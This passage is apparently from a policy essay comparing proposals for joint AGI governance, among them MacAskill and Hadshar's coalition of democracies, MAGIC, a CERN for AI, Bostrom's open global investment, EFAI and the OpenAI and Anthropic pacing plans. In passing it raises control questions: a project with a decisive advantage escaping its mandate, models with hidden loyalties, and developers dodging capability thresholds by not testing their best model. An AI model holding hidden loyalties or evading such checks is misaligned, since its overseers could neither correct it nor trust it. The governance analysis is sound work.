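Everyone has a claim to be represented in a project that might come to rule them. MacAskill and Hadshar still favour a coalition of democracies, partly for practical reasons. Global democracy would require the US to give up a lot of power, and pushing hard for it might lead the US to build AGI alone.

They also argue that the long-term gain from including everyone may be small. Most of those affected, such as future people, animals and digital minds, would have no vote either way. Among people alive now, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The arithmetic holds for their eight likely members, whose combined population of about 750 million is almost nine orders of magnitude more than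 one ruler and about one order of magnitude less than all of humanity.

MacAskill and Hadshar want a large number of people represented in order to get a diversity of moral views, so that at least some of the parties are thoughtful and different views can reach compromises. But the number of people represented is a poor measure of that diversity. A council of 100 people drawn by lot from the whole world would have a better than 99% chance of including any given view that 5% of humanity holds, yet it would count as representing only 100 people, or two orders of magnitude. The eight countries count for far more, with 750 million people, but none is in Africa or Latin America, and none has a Muslim or Hindu majority. People with the missing views do live in these countries, but the board would hear from the eight governments, each reflecting whoever won its last election.

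Comparing the steps in orders of magnitude also obscures how many people the coalition leaves out. The coalition represents about 9% of humanity, and the final step brings in the other 91%. For anyone who cares about consent as well as a good mix of views, that final step is the larger one. The comparison does support the weaker claim that moving from one ruler to several independent governments does more to prevent the worst outcomes than adding further governments would.

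The third argument concerns public attitudes. MacAskill and Hadshar cite Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), a survey of 24 countries. They report that 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the likely member states. Pew's headline figure for all 24 countries is a median of 31%, the same as the coalition's figure. The 64% probably comes from weighting countries by population. India, where 85% approved of at least one of the two systems, has about two-fifths of the combined population.

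So the 33-point gap comes largely from a few populous countries, especially India. The gap would matter in a global vote by head count, which MacAskill and Hadshar oppose, but much less if countries have fixed vote shares. Pew didn't survey China or Russia, so its results can't show what the coalition would gain by leaving them out.

Some people inside the coalition also approve of strongman rule. The Independent puts approval at 32% in the US and 37% in the UK. On the narrower question of a strong leader alone, Scroll.in reports that at least a quarter of people in the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea are in favor. In the UK, 47% of people with below-median incomes approved of an authoritarian system, compared with 27% of the rest, but nobody proposes excluding poorer Britons from the coalition for that reason.

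The answers do reflect real attitudes, since support for authoritarian systems is higher where fewer people think it important that opposition parties can operate freely. In Indonesia, 77% approved of an authoritarian system and 47% valued free opposition, while in Sweden the figures were 8% and 93%. But people were judging whether a system would be good for their own country, which isn't the same as wanting it or voting for it. When Pew asked an open-ended question about how to improve democracy, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. We also can't tell from the answers how a government would vote on a board that controlled superintelligence. The practical argument about American consent is the best of the three, and it doesn't depend on the survey or the head count.

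### Why a limited mandate may fail when it matters most

If the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, no court, sanction or rival state can force it to keep to its mandate. The mandate then binds the project only if something inside it enforces the limits, such as an AI that refuses orders outside the mandate, or several members who can each shut the project down. Without that advantage, outsiders can still punish a breach, and the limits are fairly easy to enforce. But competitors are then close behind, and the members have gained less by pooling their efforts.

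The same lead that lets a joint project be cautious could also let it dominate others. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model with full information, a leader needs twice the lead to be twice as careful. But a larger lead also leaves outsiders less able to restrain the project's board.

A project can reduce the risk that it will dominate others by using part of its lead for safety work. If it is six months ahead and pauses for five months to test its systems, it becomes safer and has only one month of lead left. Sponsors could therefore require the project to slow down before it reaches superintelligence. This helps only if rivals also use the time to make their own systems safe, and somebody has to enforce the pause just when continuing would bring the project the most power.

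Sponsors won't know in advance whether a decisive advantage is coming, and they can insist on internal safeguards only while the project still needs their money, chips and consent. Safeguards would lose them some speed and money if the intelligence explosion turns out to be slow, but if it turns out to be fast, sponsors who left them out may be unable to add them later. Even someone who thinks a fast explosion is 10% likely should probably want the safeguards in place before AGI arrives.

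### A singleton set up on purpose

If a joint project might end up ruling the world anyway, governments could instead openly set out to found a world authority. One reason to prefer this, according to Bostrom, is that the first company, state or person to gain superintelligence might form a singleton for its own benefit, while a singleton agreed on beforehand could share the gains more fairly.

An openly founded world government would be more legitimate, if enough countries agreed to it. Their citizens would know they were choosing a government and could demand courts, elections and rights. Sponsors of a joint laboratory would have consented only to a laboratory, and outsiders would not have consented to anything. But agreement on a world government is a long way off. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts at limited world government,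 both followed world wars. Creating a singleton by force, against states that can fight back, would do harm of its own and forfeit the legitimacy. It is therefore more realistic to compare a limited consortium that a few countries might sign soon with a world constitution that might be possible only after a catastrophe.

A consortium without a decisive advantage is also easier to undo than a singleton. Members can leave, let the treaty lapse or build their own systems. A singleton might be permanent. A good one could keep different societies within it as a safeguard, but only for as long as it chose to. Once a consortium has a decisive advantage, it is no easier to undo than a singleton, and it may be worse governed, because nobody designed its board to rule. Making the first arrangement temporary, as MacAskill and Hadshar recommend, helps only if the board can't refuse to step down.

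A singleton is better than a limited consortium at stopping rivals because, by definition, it can prevent threats to its supremacy. A limited consortium can refuse to approve its members' training runs, withhold chips from others and try to stay ahead. It can't order a non-member to shut down a data centre unless its sponsors give it powers that would bring it much closer to a world government. The consortium would need little power over outsiders if a careful first project could defend the world against careless later ones. But if a single badly aligned system could do irreparable harm even years later, somebody would have to be able to stop every developer, and a consortium with authority only over its own models couldn't do that.

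## Merging development into one project

A joint project's board gets its power from commanding the AI, so that power depends on who holds the weights and who employs the people able to train the next model. Calls for a merger often leave this open. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, defines a "CERN for AI" and lists questions the definition doesn't settle, including how many countries take part, whether the project is a government agency or a non-profit that governments fund, and whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies.

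Proposals for merging take four main forms. A treaty could create one laboratory and bar everyone else from building advanced AI. Governments could found a research centre that works alongside AI companies, or own a project and hire companies to carry it out. In the loosest form, companies stay in charge and sell shares to the whole world. The forms differ in who employs the researchers, who owns the weights, who pays, who may use the results and whether anyone else may keep building.

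### The only permitted laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. They define the laboratory as exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported.

To keep the project exclusive, member states would order cloud providers to block training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit that Scher and colleagues later chose for their halt, and would check one another's enforcement. Runs above a lower threshold would need regular audits. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Developers of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

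Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the limit would have to fall as training methods improved. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, the 2023 limit would have to be about 4 × 10^22 today to stop the same models. Inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters every year, so governments would need more and more power over owners of chips, even if the laboratory's own mandate never grew.

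Inside the laboratory, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones whose safety they could prove. They would slowly move on to more capable models if they succeeded, and stop and wait for a breakthrough if they failed. This rule partly answers the objection that adding governments to a board doesn't make a superintelligence safe, because the laboratory wouldn't build one until it knew how to make it safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for safer architectures. A laboratory that followed the rule strictly might never get past the first step, in which case MAGIC would amount to a moratorium combined with a research institute.

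Research on safer designs could also backfire. If a method for getting the same ability from a smaller opaque model leaked, others might use it to make the largest models far stronger. The laboratory would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

To prevent leaks, Hausenloy and colleagues would cut the laboratory off from the internet, limit what its scientists know about each other's work, threaten leakers with prison, and bar former staff from similar work. They suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that this much secrecy is possible, because the US military hid it from 1942 to 1946 even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949. Secrets are harder to keep from a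 rival state than from the public, and MAGIC would recruit its staff from all over the world.

A single laboratory also means only one attempt at alignment. As an alternative, Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to secure.

Any country could join, perhaps after the US and China had led the way. All members would take part in the moratorium, but only carefully selected researchers would see the most advanced work. The first benefits would be scientific results from narrow AI, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share. If the laboratory later judged general-purpose systems safe enough, member states might deploy them and share the profits. The proposal does not specify who would then hold the weights and decide whom the systems obey, though this would matter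 more to the members than how they divided the profits.

The MAGIC proposal also sets aside how to get governments to accept a moratorium and which laws would enforce it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest only that the US and a few other countries could start with national bans and later turn them into a treaty. In 2023 a few countries could oversee most of the world's advanced AI development. Today the group would have to include China from the start, and no ban could recall published models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. One of the proposal's precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. Manufacturers had safer chemicals to switch to, but MAGIC would have to invent safer AI.

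Versions of the plan differ on who enforces the ban. In the original proposal, member states do. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also recommends MAGIC, gives the laboratory the task of "preventing other actors from illegally developing advanced AI". The original proposal suits a limited mandate better, because it would give the body with the strongest AI no legal authority over anyone else.

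Miotti (2026), one of MAGIC's designers, has since called for a ban on superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion piece that Time published in September, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A ban is compatible with MAGIC, which would start from national bans, but governments could also ban superintelligence without founding a laboratory.

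### A shared research centre

People call almost any large public AI facility a "CERN for AI". In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, described a programme of AI data centres as "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Datacenter Forum's *EU launches InvestAI to mobilise 200 billion investment in AI*. Scientists and companies would share the machines but run separate projects. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that Europe needs a real pan-European research centre instead.

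*Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out such a centre in detail. The centre would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and would spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic questions, such as what goes on inside a model. CFG also wants it to be able to advance the world's most capable systems one day, so it could become a frontier developer as well as a safety institute.

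A research programme at the centre would go through these stages:

1. A programme director spends three months refining a plan and defending it before the centre's leaders and independent experts.
2. The leadership assigns the programme to a lower or an upper security tier.
3. In the lower tier, universities and companies across Europe usually do the work with their own staff. In the upper tier, the centre's own employees nearly always do it, often at a secure site.
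4. After five to seven years the programme ends, and the centre publishes the results or licenses them to companies.

The centre would release its most advanced models in one of three ways, depending on how dangerous they are. It would publish the weights of models that pose little risk. If a model was too dangerous to publish, approved companies could get the weights in exchange for funding research and then build products on them. The centre would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell only access. Selling access would make the centre a business with a product team and give its members a financial reason to keep it going.

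National governments would appoint political representatives to the centre's board. Two independent expert boards would advise them, and companies would have no vote. CFG also wants the members to agree in advance on extra checks that take effect when models reach certain capabilities. Any consortium could agree on such checks early, when sponsors are more likely to accept them because no one yet knows whose plans they will block.

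CFG estimates the cost at €30 to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Most of the money would come from the EU, member governments and private partners, and the centre could add to it by licensing models and renting out spare computers. AI chips last about four years, so the members would have to replace most of the equipment soon after the initial funding ran out.

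Despite its name, this plan takes little from CERN. Its research structure comes mainly from ARPA, the US defence research agency. Its legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money and sell what it makes. CFG rejects CERN's form, an intergovernmental organisation, because it would take too long to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, started work as a Joint Undertaking ten months after it was proposed. It then had trouble hiring and ended 2023 with 36 staff, which CFG blames partly on self-imposed hiring rules.

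Some features of CERN would still suit a joint AI project. According to CFG, CERN's members commit to funding it for at least seven years, and a laboratory that plans large training runs would need a similar commitment. CERN also has full members, associates and observers. Similar tiers would let an AI centre accept a country's money without giving it access to dangerous models. Scientists take what they learn at CERN back to their home institutions, and this would work equally well for research on AI safety.

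The differences between CERN and a joint AI project matter more for superintelligence. CERN has no race to worry about because no country wants to build a second Large Hadron Collider on its own, but any rich company can buy AI chips. A thief could also copy model weights onto a disk, which is impossible with a collider. CERN publishes its results because knowledge of particle collisions gives nobody power over other states. CERN has therefore never had much temptation to exceed its narrow mandate, and its success is weak evidence that a laboratory with a superintelligence would stay within its own mandate.

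A shared centre also leaves every other developer free to continue. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding a sixth team to five hostile ones raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 83% if skill matters little and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. CFG's centre might still reduce the danger if other developers adopted its safety methods. It wouldn't need to build its own frontier models to provide that benefit, and the sponsors could leave such work out of its mandate.

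### A contracted developer

The leading companies already have the staff, code and computers for frontier development, so governments could own a project and hire them to do the work. Forethought's draft proposes this arrangement, following Intelsat, which bought its satellites from private manufacturers. The joint body would own the models and control their specification and release, while the researchers would still work for the companies.

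This is probably the fastest way to put frontier development under joint control. A new laboratory would have to recruit people and build data centres, and might lose a three-month lead before its first training run. With this approach, the sponsors would also need fewer staff of their own, though they would still need some.

Even if the sponsors owned the weights, they would still depend on the contractor's knowledge of how to train the model. If they dismissed the contractor, they could keep running the current model but would lose the people who knew how to train the next one. The contractor could also use what it had learned in its own products, so the sponsors might be paying for a private competitor. Forethought's limit on outside training would help, because a contractor based in a member state would need the joint body's approval to train a larger model for itself.

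Contractors also know far more about their systems than the boards that oversee them do, and even METR's evaluators had to rely on Anthropic for internal data. A consortium could write full access into the contract, but a board of diplomats could make little use of it, so each major sponsor would need engineers at the contractor's site who could read the training code and test the model themselves.

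A second contractor would make the sponsors less dependent on the first and restore some of the mutual inspection that Hadshar and Davidson fear a merger would destroy. Two full training efforts would be very expensive at the prices Forethought expects. A cheaper arrangement would have one company train the model and pay a rival to search it for flaws and hidden loyalties. The rival would be good at this and would have a strong incentive to report what it found.

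Europe is already paying an outside developer on a smaller scale. The European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February, will fund one project to train a frontier model. But a government that awards a prize or grant doesn't automatically own what the winner makes, so sponsors who want to control the weights and the specification have to write those rights into the contract before they pay.

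### Open global investment

Bostrom's open global investment model asks governments to change the least. Companies would go on developing AGI, and the design adds five elements:

1. The companies welcome shareholders from all over the world.
2. Governments make it harder for themselves to seize the companies.
3. The companies adopt stricter internal governance than large firms usually have.
4. The host government sets rules for responsible development, or forms a partnership with the companies.
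5. Countries add international agreements where these are useful and feasible.

Bostrom thinks the present order is already a rough version of this. If there were several such companies, they would continue to race each other, although they might have many of the same owners. If there were only one, the host government could waive antitrust law so that the company could buy its rivals, and could restrict the remaining rivals' access to chips. Only the single-company version merges development, and Bostrom doesn't say which version is better.

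He illustrates it with a US company that has three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company could reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give the 1,000-vote shares to its founders and other key parties. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The numbers are only illustrative, but with this structure, people who own very little of the company can control it. If the founders held 1% of all shares, each carrying 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

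Bostrom judges the model on how many people it includes, whether powerful actors would have reasons to support it, whether anyone could put it into practice in time, and whether it would survive the strain of an intelligence explosion. He thinks no design does well on every criterion, so it is fairest to compare the model with other realistic plans.

#### How inclusive it would be

Bostrom measures inclusiveness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock holdings. If the US nationalised the project, the coefficient would be about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes, because they are 4.2% of humanity. Worldwide shareholding therefore looks somewhat fairer than nationalisation.

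Bostrom's proposal looks no fairer than a consortium. The eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider likely members contain about 9% of humanity, so equal stakes for all their citizens would give a Gini coefficient of 0.91. Governments rarely share gains equally, so this figure is idealised, but Bostrom makes the same assumption about the US. The figure for his own proposal covers share ownership, and the special voting classes would make control much less equal than ownership.

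People too poor to buy shares would have little direct influence. Bostrom replies that they would have even less in a purely American project, and that governments, charities or religious bodies could buy shares for them. Taxes on the companies and their shareholders would spread some of the gains more widely.

#### Whether property rights would hold

The main argument for the model is that it relies on property law, which courts and investors already know how to defend. Foreign governments and wealthy investors would lose money if the host government seized the company, so they would resist. But the host government could still block products, vet staff or shut down development until the company met safety standards. In a crisis, it could also break its promises to foreign shareholders, much as Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

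Bostrom suggests ways to deter a government from seizing the company. The company could spread its data centres over several countries, so that other governments would have something to seize in return. He also imagines a lock that would let a set number of parties, acting together, disable critical hardware remotely. Without something like it, control of the company could depend on one government.

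#### Whether rivals would stop racing

China might continue its own projects even if it owned a large part of the American company, because it couldn't count on access to the technology's military uses. Bostrom accepts this and points out that other realistic plans have the same problem.

Shares could still make rivals somewhat less eager to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states pause together once their fear reaches about 1.6. That threshold would fall modestly, to about 1.1, if shareholdings made a rival's safe win worth a fifth as much to a state as its own. This estimate assumes that governments value profits as highly as power.

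#### Getting rich from a dangerous technology

Some readers of the proposal also objected that it was disheartening to see people make fortunes by gambling with humanity's future. One suggested that the leaders of such a project should permanently give up the chance to own more than a few million dollars, but added that leaders without money of their own might be easier for richer people to control.

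A cap on leaders' wealth would also leave the shareholders' motives unchanged. They would elect the board, and most would want it to continue development when a pause would cost them money. Bostrom suggests the company could become a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors put a public mission ahead of profit. The board could then pause development, but shareholders could replace directors who paused for too long. Some votes would therefore have to belong to people with no financial interest in the outcome, and Bostrom wants non-profit organisations to hold a significant share.

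The reader also wondered whether work on this model would take effort away from stopping AGI development altogether. This is a real danger, because worldwide shareholding would give many more people a reason to oppose a halt. If a quarter of the world's pension funds owned AGI shares, a government that shut the company down would reduce its own citizens' pensions.

### The European Future AI Initiative

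The nearest thing to a joint government project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is only a few days old. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes it as a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment.

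EFAI is a non-profit, and its private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The governments' main contribution is time on public computers. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary and so a weaker source, gives the amount as 100 million GPU hours a year. (A GPU is the type of chip on which developers train AI.)

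That would keep about 11,400 chips running all year. CFG reported in early 2025 that OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. If each of EFAI's chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100, the laboratory would have about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. Training one model with all of them would take only a seventh of what Forethought's draft would let members use without special approval. The same training run would exceed MAGIC's much lower legal limit on its third day.

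EFAI's budget is also tiny beside a leading company's. The private money comes to €160 million a year, and the public computing adds €200 million at an assumed price of €2 per GPU hour. CFG reports that Microsoft's chief executive planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, about 200 times EFAI's combined total. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's figure is almost two years old and covers data centres for customers as well as research. But EFAI would also be small compared with CFG's proposal for Europe, which called for at least €30 billion over three years.

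The founders want Europe to have its own capability so that it depends less on American and Chinese technology. They aren't seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, and EFAI has no power to stop anyone else from building it. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) also describes this aim and reports that the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski sits on the advisory committee.

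The laboratory will look for new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA. This is a sensible choice for a small budget, because a new idea can be cheap to test. But to turn one into a frontier model, EFAI would need far more money from its members, or a company to take over the work. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* says the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year, so a model that cost $1 billion in 2027 would be followed by one costing about $12 billion in 2029.

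The same CFG article describes a very similar non-profit that France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists world models among its early research topics. EFAI is probably this project with more members and a new name. If so, it launched at least eight months late, and its research will start more than a year after the original launch date. A consortium trying to protect a three-month lead could lose it during a delay that long. EFAI's members also had far less to negotiate than the members of a con­sortium under Forethought's draft or MAGIC would, because none of them has to stop a company from training its own models.

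The four forms of merger answer the main questions as follows:

| Question | Only permitted laboratory (MAGIC) | Shared research centre | Contracted developer | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers? | The laboratory | The centre for sensitive work, partner institutions for most of the rest | The hired companies | The companies |
| Who owns the weights? | Not settled, though the laboratory would hold them at first | The centre, which publishes or licenses some of them | The joint body | The companies |
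| Who pays? | Member states | The EU, member governments and private partners | The sponsors | Shareholders, perhaps with government subsidies |
| Who may use the results? | Member states, after safety checks | Everyone, licensed companies or paying customers, depending on the danger | Customers, on terms the sponsors set | Customers, within the host government's rules |
| May others keep building? | Only below a low computing limit | Yes | Members only below a high computing limit, unless the joint body approves | Yes, though the host may hinder rivals if it backs a single company |

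## Keeping separate projects in step

Sponsors that can't agree on who should own the weights or employ the researchers may still agree on how fast to develop AI. Each keeps its own laboratory, staff and models, and all promise to hold back, run the same tests or share certain work once AI reaches an agreed level. Under this looser kind of consortium, there are still competitors to inspect each other's systems, and nobody has to take over a company, but any sponsor can leave and still have a working frontier project.

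### What an agreement has to contain

The sponsors first need a measure of capability. Training computation is the easiest to check, but a fixed limit allows stronger models every year as methods improve. Benchmark scores track ability more directly, but a developer can avoid a threshold by not testing its best model. Sponsors who mainly fear an intelligence explosion could measure the pace of research. But if the threshold were twice the earlier pace, METR's range for Anthropic is so wide that one side could argue the company was far below it and the other that it was well above.

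Separate projects also need a trigger: a threshold and somebody with the authority to declare that a developer has reached it. A number fixed in advance leaves less room for lobbying but may no longer be suitable by the time a developer reaches it. A panel of experts can use judgment but would depend on the company under review for most of its data. The trigger has to cover models that a company uses only internally, because those may already be doing its AI research.

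The developers might then only have to share their safety findings with each other, or they might have to wait some weeks before using a new model for AI research, or stop training until they have shown that their safeguards work. The most demanding requirement is that developers who are behind give up their own projects and help the leader.

Someone then has to check that companies are complying. Inspectors can tell from power use and chip logs whether a large training run has stopped. It is much harder to verify that a company is keeping a model out of one kind of research, because the same model will be doing permitted work on the same computers. An evaluator would have to read the tasks that researchers give the model, and some would be ambiguous. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness. The speed of detection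 also matters. A company that cheats gains about ten days if a checker finds the breach within ten days and the others may then resume, but it gains the whole waiting period if the breach stays hidden until the next release.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the most demanding kind of promise, which was to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter, which *mission culture values* reproduces, leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a lower bar than Forethought's.

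The idea is attractive because it can increase the leader's lead. In the race model with full information, a leader can be only as careful as its lead over the next team allows. Suppose the second team is one month behind the leader and the third is four months behind. If the second team joins the leader, the lead grows from one month to four, and the leader also gains staff and computers.

But the Charter doesn't specify who estimates the chance of success, who judges whether the other project is safety-conscious, or what assistance means. OpenAI might lend a few safety researchers, or it might hand over its chips and model weights. The leading project owes nothing specific in return, such as a vote on the model specification, so a company that kept the promise could give up its bargaining power before negotiating any terms.

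The trigger also works badly in a close race, which is when it would be most useful. If three companies each had an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78%. But none would pass the better-than-even test, so none of them would have to stop competing. If two companies are level, each can also say that the other isn't ahead.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause. In its more recent statement of values, *our principles*, OpenAI expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts before going further, but it doesn't promise to do so or set a numerical trigger. It also reserves the right to revise its principles as it learns more, provided it is open about the changes. A consortium's designer can borrow the Charter's idea but shouldn't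 count on OpenAI to act on it.

### Shared limits and waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a plan for restraint. OpenAI's plan would synchronise how capable AI becomes, while the plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would synchronise how soon a new model can help build the next one.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase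 in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

The frontier labs themselves would agree on the limits. A company that broke the voluntary agreement would lose some reputation but face little other penalty unless a regulator adopted the same limits. Capability beyond the human level is also hard to measure. Examiners can set questions that people can answer, and can check some answers that people couldn't have found, but they have no established scale for how far a system is above people in general. A treaty therefore couldn't yet use a limit such as "twice as capable as the best scientists".

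Altman and Brockman also say that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is an argument for synchronising projects instead of merging them, and it resembles Hadshar and Davidson's.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but thinks the industry must slow down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five elements of the law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

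1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers examine the models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
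5. Companies may not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Under this plan the state would decide, and a company that skipped the wait would break the law. The testers' power to block its next training run would probably deter it more than a fine, since companies this large might accept a fine to keep their lead.

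Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Parekh says this delay will last six weeks or more and notes that Amodei describes all these steps as experiments. Anthropic is therefore acting without coordinating with other developers, and it can stop at any time.

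Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short and thinks developers need to stop altogether. He roughly assumes that once self-improvement takes off, the dangerous period will last six more generations of Claude models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, a serious slowdown if the companies use the time well. Only the experiment is in force so far, but the legal proposal deserves more attention because of its longer waits.

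### A standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up an AI standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

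Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a US-led body of this kind on 14 July, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). The companies first wanted the government to take part. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

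SAFA would align the companies' safety practices. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. None of this would control the speed of development, so three companies could pass every audit and still race each other as fast as their computing power allowed.

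The companies haven't settled who will belong to SAFA or who will run it. 李 says that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably escape the first round of assessments, though SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. The first round would then leave out some of the developers with the least control over how people use their models.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies also haven't said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. FINRA can also fine its members, and a federal agency supervises it. A company that left SAFA could immediately go on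 training models.

A wider agreement exists, but it is voluntary. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six large American technology companies signed it with the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that it includes internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and that the government is considering making it legally binding. Meta and Nvidia attended the meeting, so a binding version might cover companies that SAFA would not. Like SAFA, though, the accord concerns how companies check their systems more than when they build them.

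### Antitrust law and the charge of capture

Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls under cover of a research-sharing agreement. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 1978 engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies would have to make a similar argument to defend a joint pause.

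Companies run less legal risk when they agree on testing methods than when they agree on dates. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to exempt AI companies that share information about threats. That exemption would probably cover a warning about a dangerous capability but not a 60-day wait. Anthropic avoids the problem by waiting alone, and Amodei's law would avoid it by making the wait compulsory. So however much the companies trust each other, they can't easily set up the pacing part of a consortium without a government order or exemption.

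Companies that ask for government help can be accused of regulatory capture, meaning that they shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Some people who spoke about SAFA feared that it would shut out competitors, especially developers of open-weight models. The timing of earlier warnings also made people suspicious. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic called for a pause only days after filing confidentially to go public.

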